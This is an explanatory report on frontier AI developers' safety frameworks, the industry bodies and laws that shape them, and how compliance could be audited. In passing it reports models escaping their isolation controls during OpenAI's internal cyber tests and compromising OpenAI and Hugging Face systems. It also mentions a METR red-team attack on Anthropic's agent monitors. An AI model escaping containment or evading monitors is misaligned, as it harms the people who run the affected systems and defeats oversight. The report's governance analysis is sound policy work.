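# How frontier AI developers' safety frameworks are mapped to shared standards and audited

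## What safety frameworks, standards and audits are

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 such companies have published safety frameworks, which are their own policies on how they identify, test for and limit severe risks from their models, such as help with making a biological weapon. A standard is a written set of requirements or good practices for more than one company. A compliance audit uses evidence and stated criteria to check whether a company did what its framework or a standard requires.

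Outside audits of this kind are new. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks have the same core, though their titles vary (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the usual parts: the risks covered, the thresholds, the tests, the mitigations and the governance. One entry from the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* shows how these parts fit together.

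The company covers four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and models that speed up AI research or escape human control. In each area it sets at least one capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the cyber threshold when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" for the company to expect additional harm on a severe scale. Uplift means help beyond what an attacker would have without generative AI.

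Staff run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, to learn how close it is to a threshold in the developer's safety framework. Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. It also sets lower "alert thresholds". A model that reaches one might cross the framework's threshold before the next full assessment.

A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards to lower risk. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. For the cyber threshold, Google DeepMind recommends, but does not require, a security level that includes defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The company may also accept a model because its security matches what other developers apply to similar models. Other safeguards apply to the released model, such as monitoring, identity checks on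 users and detection of prompts meant to bypass its restrictions.

Finally, the frameworks cover who makes decisions. Google DeepMind releases such a model to outsiders only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable with the help of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is tolerable. The framework does not name that function. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their case relies heavily on Anthropic adding little to the risk that other developers' models already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve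 it.

The three policies cover overlapping but different risks. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Only Google DeepMind sets a threshold for manipulation.

They also differ in how firmly they bind, which matters more for an audit. OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model at its "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's framework now has two columns, one for what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide recommendations, so an auditor could find the company in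 breach of its own plans but not of those recommendations.

### How the frameworks arose

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that version tied required protections to levels of capability and committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025), and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024.

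Four days later the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, promising to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The commitments were not legally binding. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in Tech Monitor and said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

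The Frontier Model Forum counted twelve developers with published frameworks in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the frameworks shared an outline but differed substantially. xAI and Magic relied more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most of the others did. Nvidia and Cohere put more weight on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophic risks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the frameworks.

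Developers keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework in under three years, and the February 2026 rewrite first separated its own plans from its advice to the industry. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. Checking whether a company followed its policy therefore requires first establishing which version applied at the time.

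### Four questions that people confuse

A headline that a company "passed" or "failed" on safety could be an answer to any of these:

1. Is the framework good enough?
2. Does it match a standard?
3. Does the company follow it?
4. Is the model safe?

Each needs different evidence, and a good answer to one is weak evidence on the rest.

Judging whether a framework is good enough takes criteria, which are precise statements against which someone scores a framework or judges a company's conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%. They rate only the documents, and the paper lists as a limitation that documented commitments may not reflect practice. A developer may do more or less than it has written down.

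A weak framework can be very easy to follow. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause keeps its word whether or not it pauses. An audit would find that the company had kept this promise, but the reader would learn almost nothing from that finding.

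To map a framework to a standard, someone takes each requirement of the standard and finds the passage of the framework that meets it, or records that none does. A match doesn't guarantee that a company manages risk well, because a company can meet a requirement to describe its method by accurately describing a poor one. A recorded gap can also be misleading, because companies spread their commitments over several documents. Anthropic limits its policy to the measures it considers most central and deals with further legal requirements elsewhere. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. It overlaps with OpenAI's better-known Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Someone who mapped only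 the Preparedness Framework could record gaps that the *Frontier Governance Framework* fills.

Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) describes an early case of a company checking whether it had followed its own framework. In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year and found that it had fallen short of the letter of its policy in a few places. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and counting the best attempt. Tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe of the three-day delay, but the missing techniques are more worrying, since a test that underrates a model can fail to show that it has crossed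 a threshold.

A developer can have a framework and still have an unsafe model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had had a framework since 2023. The incident alone does not show whether anyone violated it, because staff can follow every step of a policy and still be wrong about what a model will do.

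Some developers separate these questions in their own rules. Google DeepMind's yearly review has one part on whether the framework is suitable for managing the risks and another on whether the company followed it. Anthropic commits to commissioning a third-party review about once a year, focused on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It has a separate process for outside experts to judge the reasoning in its risk reports.

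### Evaluations, audits, certificates and inspections

Four kinds of check come up constantly in this field, and press reports often use "audit" for all of them.

| Check | Who does it | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Company staff or outside testers | What a model can do or tends to do, under the conditions of the test |
| Compliance audit | Internal auditors or an outside auditor | Whether the company did what stated criteria required, over a stated period |
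| Certificate | A certification body, after its own audit | That a company's system for managing some matter met a named standard, within a stated scope, when the body checked |
| Regulator's inspection | A public authority with legal powers | Whether the company broke the law, and so whether to order changes or seek a penalty |

Certificates are the easiest to read too much into. A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, without having any policy on biological weapons.

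Much of the outside work on frontier models so far fits none of the four neatly. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The same month, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. The public arguably learns more about danger from expert work like this than it would from a check of deadlines. But METR was judging the quality of an argument and the strength of a defence, whereas a compliance auditor would have checked whether Anthropic did what it had promised in writing.

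An internal audit is done by company staff who did not do the work under review and who report to the board. An outside reviewer is any person or body, not run by the company, that evaluates its models or audits its conduct. Some are embedded evaluators, who have continuing access to the company much like an employee's. Accreditation is formal recognition by a separate body that an auditor is competent and impartial.

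Auditors can state an assurance level, which grades how much confidence a particular conclusion deserves given the access they had and how deeply they looked. None of the labels above shows this. An auditor who read only documents the company selected should claim a lower level than one who drew her own sample of records and interviewed the people who made them.

### From requirement to consequence

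A compliance finding results from a chain of five links. The Seoul promise on deployment and Google DeepMind's policy for keeping it are a fair example.

1. **A standard's requirement.** The Seoul signatories promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds.
2. **The matching clause in the framework.** Google DeepMind releases a model that has crossed a misuse threshold to outsiders only after its governance function has found the remaining risk acceptable.
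3. **Evidence that the company carried out the clause.** For a given model, an auditor would want the risk assessment, the safety case and a record of the decision, all with dates before the release.
4. **The auditor's conclusion.** The records may support a finding that the company acted as it wrote, or contradict it, or be too thin for either.
5. **The consequence.** The Seoul commitments carry no penalty. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

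The clause is the weakest part of the example. An auditor would first have to find out who the governance function is. The framework also lets Google DeepMind skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, so the auditor would need to know how the company had classified the release. The company also judges for itself what is "acceptable". Records can prove that somebody made that judgment before the release date, but a compliance audit does not assess whether the model was safe enough to justify it.

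OpenAI's rule for Critical models gives an auditor more to check. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for development to halt at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. An auditor could therefore check whether OpenAI did any training between the date it had grounds to think the model was Critical and the date it specified the safeguards.

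A company that writes its own safety rules can change them after failing to meet them. After completing evaluations late in 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between them from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be correct, and Anthropic made the change publicly, but it still missed a deadline and then extended it. Under the current policy, the board must approve any revision in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text and a record of the changes by the day it takes effect.

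## How industry bodies write common standards

Frontier AI developers do not yet have a shared safety standard, which would be harder for a company to loosen than a policy it wrote alone. The Frontier Model Forum publishes reports on how its members write and apply their frameworks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards and certify auditors.

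### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in a joint statement on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director listed the same six members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his June 2026 testimony to a US House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026).

The Forum's members overlap only partly with the six companies behind the White House accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Nvidia's chief executive and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX, signed it. Neither Nvidia nor SpaceX is a Forum member. Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign. Six of the twelve developers that had published frameworks by 2025 are outside the Forum: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and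 xAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Applicants must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and promise at least three years of financial support. The Forum lists no inspections of existing members and no grounds for expelling them.

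The Frontier Model Forum has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for business associations, although its *Our mission* rules out lobbying. Members' fees fund the Forum, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. That is enough to hold meetings and write reports, but a body that tested frontier models itself would need far more money for specialists and computing power.

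Each member company of the Frontier Model Forum has one seat on its operating board, and four of the six people in those seats have policy or global affairs in their job titles. The founders promised an advisory board in 2023, and in 2024 the Forum still expected one, with leaders from across the AI field. The Forum's current description of its governance no longer mentions an advisory board and names only the member companies as overseers.

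### How members' practice becomes a published report

The Forum has four workstreams: biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. The biology workstream is the best documented example of how a shared practice emerges. Biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies met in bi-monthly working groups to discuss threats, tests, thresholds and safeguards. Their discussions informed three of the Forum's shorter papers, called issue briefs. One sorted biological safety tests into types. Another proposed three tiers for sharing the results: public, limited to trusted experts, and kept within the company. The last, in May 2025, described an emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold.

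Longer technical reports often build on the briefs. The Forum published a brief on thresholds in February 2025, a technical report on the same subject in June and a report applying thresholds to cyber risks in February 2026. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*, this work draws heavily on member companies and outside experts, and the Forum reviews the material before releasing it. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* says cyber papers go through "rigorous expert review" because a careless one could help attackers. The Forum also sends its views to official standard-setters. Its *Publications* includes a September 2025 comment on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's outline for a testing standard.

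This method works well for spreading a practice that one or two companies already follow, but it seems much less likely to produce a requirement that none of them meets. The Forum's account of the frameworks workstream also mentions no vote or public comment period, so outsiders cannot see who objected to what.

### What the technical reports settle and what they leave open

The Forum published five technical reports on frameworks between April 2025 and February 2026. The reports give companies a common vocabulary and order of work: test the model, compare the results with a threshold, add safeguards, then judge the remaining risk. They leave most of the hard decisions, including how much risk is too much, to each company.

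The Frontier Model Forum describes its April 2025 report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, as a snapshot of current practices. A capability assessment checks whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety. It usually combines several evaluations with expert analysis of the results, so an auditor who asked only for test scores would miss how the company interpreted them. Companies choose their own tests, and their choice may depend on their resources and the planned release. By August 2025, the Forum had acknowledged that the lack of technical standards for these tests made results from different assessors hard to compare.

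**Thresholds.** *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* followed in June 2025. The Forum distinguishes four ways to draw the line, and its later cyber report sets out the trade-offs:

- A compute threshold uses the computing power spent on training. It is the easiest to measure, but more computing does not always mean more danger.
- A risk threshold states an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. It measures the right thing, but nobody can estimate it reliably.
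- A capability threshold names a dangerous ability. It tracks risk better than computing power does and is easier to measure than risk itself.
- An outcome threshold describes a specific harmful scenario and asks how much the model contributes to it. Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test.

Members' cyber policies most often use capability thresholds. The Forum suggests, but does not require, a mixed approach in which companies use computing power to decide which models need a closer look, then compare those models with a reference model to see whether they are materially more capable.

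**Mitigations.** Also in June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) described the safeguards that members use or are researching against three groups of threats: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and models that can act autonomously or improve themselves. It also documents the known limits of these safeguards, so an auditor can ask whether a company planned for them. But in the process the Forum sets out, each developer judges whether its own safeguards are effective and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

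The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is the report most closely related to auditing. It describes three possible roles for outside assessors, who can confirm a company's own work, test its safety claims with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the company lacks.

To confirm a company's safety claims, an assessor might rerun important tests, usually those with surprising results or scores close to a threshold. She might also review the method, such as whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving, or check whether the company's safety conclusions follow from its evidence. Rerunning tests is hard because she needs nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and even then the model's answers vary.

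The Forum says the report does not cover "regulatory compliance assessments" or broader AI auditing. The closest it comes is that an assessor may confirm that a company's evaluations match its internal requirements, which is much narrower than checking a whole framework, including who approved a release and when. The report leaves developers to choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look. It describes "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", which it says did not yet exist.

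The Forum planned a follow-up to map these three jobs to established testing terms and standards, but no such title appears in its list of publications up to July 2026. The document would have helped auditors, because other industries already have detailed standards for what an outside check must include.

**Cyber risks.** In its latest and most specific technical report, from February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum finds that members' policies converge on two cyber thresholds: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack without human help.

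The report then lists the members' own thresholds side by side, and here the members appear to agree less. Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled" attacker, roughly someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field. Microsoft has four levels, and its "high" level concerns low-to-medium skilled attackers. Meta's thresholds describe outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, and one of them covers large-scale fraud. A model that helped a graduate find and exploit new vulnerabilities, but needed her guidance throughout, could cross Amazon's threshold but none of Meta's.

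The Forum acknowledges that companies must still judge for themselves what counts as "significant" help, that this makes them harder to compare, and that agreement on the word's meaning would be useful. It also finds little agreement on what "best practice" security means, although several thresholds depend on it. Members do not have to keep the thresholds recorded in the report. The report lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, but the table of thresholds in Anthropic's current policy does not include one.

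### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority began as a proposal for a federally supervised body modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices US brokerage firms. Thomas (2026) says that he proposed a FINRA for AI in April and that Google adopted the structure in June under the name FARO. On 14 July, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis published his own version and said he wanted it running before the end of the year.

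Hassabis proposed that the leading companies pay for the body. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted independent technical experts and people from the open-source AI community on its board. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier, and test those models for safety and security. Government agencies and US national laboratories would help develop tests for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the idea.

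The federal version then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a draft executive order that won too little support inside the Trump administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

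OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, so they may change.

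The reported tasks are to:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

Compliance audits would benefit most from turning past promises into specific requirements. The Forum, for example, left "significant" help undefined. If the Standards Authority defined it, an auditor could hold several companies to the same test. Certifying auditors before those requirements exist would help less, because even a competent auditor needs something precise to check against.

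The working group has not decided whether the Standards Authority should test models itself, or how it would divide testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US Commerce Department body that already does some. 李 also reports that membership rules are undecided and that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. These developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Nobody has set out the Standards Authority's enforcement powers.

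The group has discussed several outsiders for senior posts, including former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were discussed as possible scientific advisers. Some of those discussed had not heard from the group when the report appeared.

No launch had been reported by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the White House accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors this month and, Stan reports, have voluntarily agreed to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. If they meet those dates, they will probably have hired their first auditors before the Standards Authority can certify any, and each will have its own minimum standards.

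### What FINRA and the nuclear industry have that the AI plan lacks

FINRA is a private, member-funded non-profit, but its power comes from federal law and from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Besides supervising firms, it licenses the people who work in them, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) notes.

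Federal law generally requires a firm that wants to sell securities to the public to join FINRA. FINRA drafts rules with help from the industry and must file them with the SEC, which the Cato Institute calls the "public backstop" of the arrangement. The SEC publishes the rules for comment and can reject most of them. FINRA's examiners visit the firm, read its records and question its staff. If they find a violation, FINRA can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA.

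A firm pays FINRA's fines because expulsion would end its business with the public, and expulsion has that effect only because membership is compulsory. The Standards Authority could copy FINRA's rulebook and examiners, but an AI company that disliked a ruling could still leave and keep selling its models.

The US nuclear industry shows that a self-regulator can have influence without compulsory membership. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every US company that operates a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants. It grades the plants and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, but does not publish them. A bad grade is embarrassing, and it also costs the company money because the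 industry's insurer takes grades into account when it sets premiums.

| | FINRA | INPO | Standards Authority plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Voluntary in law, universal in practice | Undecided |
| Rules | Drafted by FINRA, with SEC review | Written by INPO for its members | Planned for testing, incidents and auditors, with no agency to review them |
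| Inspections | FINRA's own examiners | Teams that include staff from other plants | Certified outside auditors; its own testing is under discussion |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Poor grades, pressure from peers, higher premiums | Not set out |
| Government's role | The SEC supervises FINRA | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates the plants directly | None planned |

INPO has also had a powerful regulator behind it. For years INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner to change its management, with much more effect.

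Frontier AI developers share one motive with the nuclear operators, because a disaster at one company could bring public anger and strict laws on all of them. In most other ways, INPO fits AI less well. Nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly served their own regions and had little to lose by showing one another their procedures. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and would hesitate to let a rival's engineers inspect their systems. The United States also has no AI regulator comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

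### The case for and against self-regulation

Companies that write their own rules have an incentive to write easy ones, and the Forum's record gives this worry some support. Its members control the board, and its reports leave the decisive judgments to each company. This does not prove that members blocked anything stricter, because people describing current practice in good faith might write much the same reports. Either way, the reports do not give auditors a firm requirement to check against.

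Defenders of self-regulation rightly reply that the companies have the expertise. Much of the evidence about how safeguards fail is inside the companies, and the cyber report is specific because their specialists contributed to it. Some members of the working group also doubt that the government's testing centre has the resources for the job. The companies' expertise is a reason to let them draft rules and help design tests, but not to give them the final decision. FINRA does not have the final decision over most of its rules either.

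Speed is another argument for industry-written standards. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports a FINRA-style body on the grounds that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking, though the same newspaper had earlier run an article calling such bodies opaque and unaccountable. The industry has not been especially fast so far. The Forum took 21 months to publish its first technical report on frameworks, though four more followed within ten months. A private body can probably revise a test faster than an agency can revise a regulation, but it may take just as long to agree on a rule that would cost its members money.

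Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to common standards because it limits what competitors may agree among themselves. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Sharing a method for testing models carries fairly little risk, but an agreement to delay releases carries much more because it restricts what customers can buy. Government supervision partly solves this problem in the securities industry, where FINRA operates. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to commission rates that the exchange had fixed under SEC supervision. A Standards Authority with no government supervisor could not rely on that protection, so by proceeding without one, the three companies may have made the strictest rules they could adopt legally riskier.

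Companies left out of the group create a different problem. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who gets to write them. Developers of open models have particular reason to worry, since they often cannot monitor users or withdraw a model after release, and many could not comply with a standard that required either. But leaving them out would leave their models unchecked, however dangerous those became. Hassabis's proposal to put open-source representatives on the board would address part of this objection, but it is unknown whether the three companies have kept that idea.

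The best argument for a common standard is that it could solve a collective action problem, which a Lawfare article describes as central to AI risk. A company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to one that does not. If the same rule binds both, neither loses by obeying it. But this argument supports a body that companies cannot leave, so the article proposed federal supervision. Much of the published case for a FINRA for AI depends on compulsory membership, which the current plan has dropped.

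Lawmakers could still make the companies' standards compulsory later. The White House accord says that it may make sense "to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. For that purpose, the details of a standard matter more than the powers of the body that writes it. Congress could adopt a precise requirement with a stated test and assign an agency to enforce it. Before adopting the Forum's current wording on cyber risks, Congress would have to define "significant".

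## What governments require of the frameworks

Some governments have turned parts of the safety frameworks into legal duties. California already requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York will do the same from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028. The European Union gets a similar result through a voluntary code of practice. Only Illinois will require an outside compliance audit. The US federal government and the United Kingdom rely on voluntary promises, including the one under which six companies are hiring auditors this month.

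### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning that harm from a model could spread across the EU on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

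The Act states these duties in a few lines. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to fill in the detail, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission another way of meeting the same duties.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories make ten commitments:

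1. Write a safety framework, follow it and keep it current.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks. These always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.
3. Analyse each risk by evaluating the model and, after release, by monitoring it.
4. Set criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead with a model only if it meets them.
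5. Add safety measures that suit the risks.
6. Protect the model against theft, by insiders as well as outsiders.
7. Send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable.
8. Make named people responsible for each part of this work, with enough money and staff to do it.
9. Track serious incidents and report them, within two days if they disrupt critical infrastructure severely.
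10. Keep records and, where this helps to reduce risk, publish summaries of the framework and the model reports.

The framework must divide each risk into tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do. These tiers work much like the capability thresholds that companies already use, but at least one tier must lie beyond what the current model has reached, and the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The company must also list the safeguards required at each tier. Manipulation is a compulsory risk, so a signatory whose main policy omits it must cover it in another document, which makes its framework harder to match to the Code.

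The Code requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, but it does not require an outside compliance audit. The testing requirement has two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and could not find qualified evaluators, though it must then treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while few people can do this work, but a company could also use it after a half-hearted search, and the AI Office would have to examine the search closely to notice.

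The company itself is mainly responsible for checking whether it followed its framework. At least once a year, it must review its own conduct, record any lapses and the reasons for them, and send the results to the AI Office. Most companies promised less than this before the Code, and the regulator now gets a written record of the lapses a company admits. However, staff may miss lapses or understate how serious they were.

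Companies can rely on the Code until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A company that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, but signing the Code does not give a company that presumption.

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act.

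The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

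These inspection powers are the strongest that any government has over the frameworks, but they only matter if the Commission decides to use them. Illinois instead requires a check every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is much narrower than SB 1047, a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). SB 53 puts the group's recommendations into law.

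SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only a "large" developer, with annual revenue above $500 million including its affiliates, must have a framework. A start-up that trained an equally capable model would still have to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents.

New York and Illinois later adopted the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under it, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

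- standards and industry best practice;
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- mitigations;
- the review of tests and mitigations before release or extensive internal use;
- the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- updates to the framework;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- serious incidents;
- internal governance;
- risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

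The template covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those in which the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

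The law's clause on standards requires a company only to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. It names no standard and does not say how much of one a company must adopt. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had studied the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and used it as general background.

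Still, the words "comply with" give the clause some force. A company that writes "we follow this standard when we test for biological risks" has made an enforceable promise. SB 53 can therefore make a voluntary standard binding if the company plainly commits to it, which also gives companies a legal reason to word their commitments vaguely.

Large developers must also report on each new model, summarising their risk assessments and saying how far outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, and they must report serious incidents within 15 days. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they followed their frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

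SB 53 does not require audits. A company must describe how it uses third parties, but it can comply even if it barely uses them. It may also loosen its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

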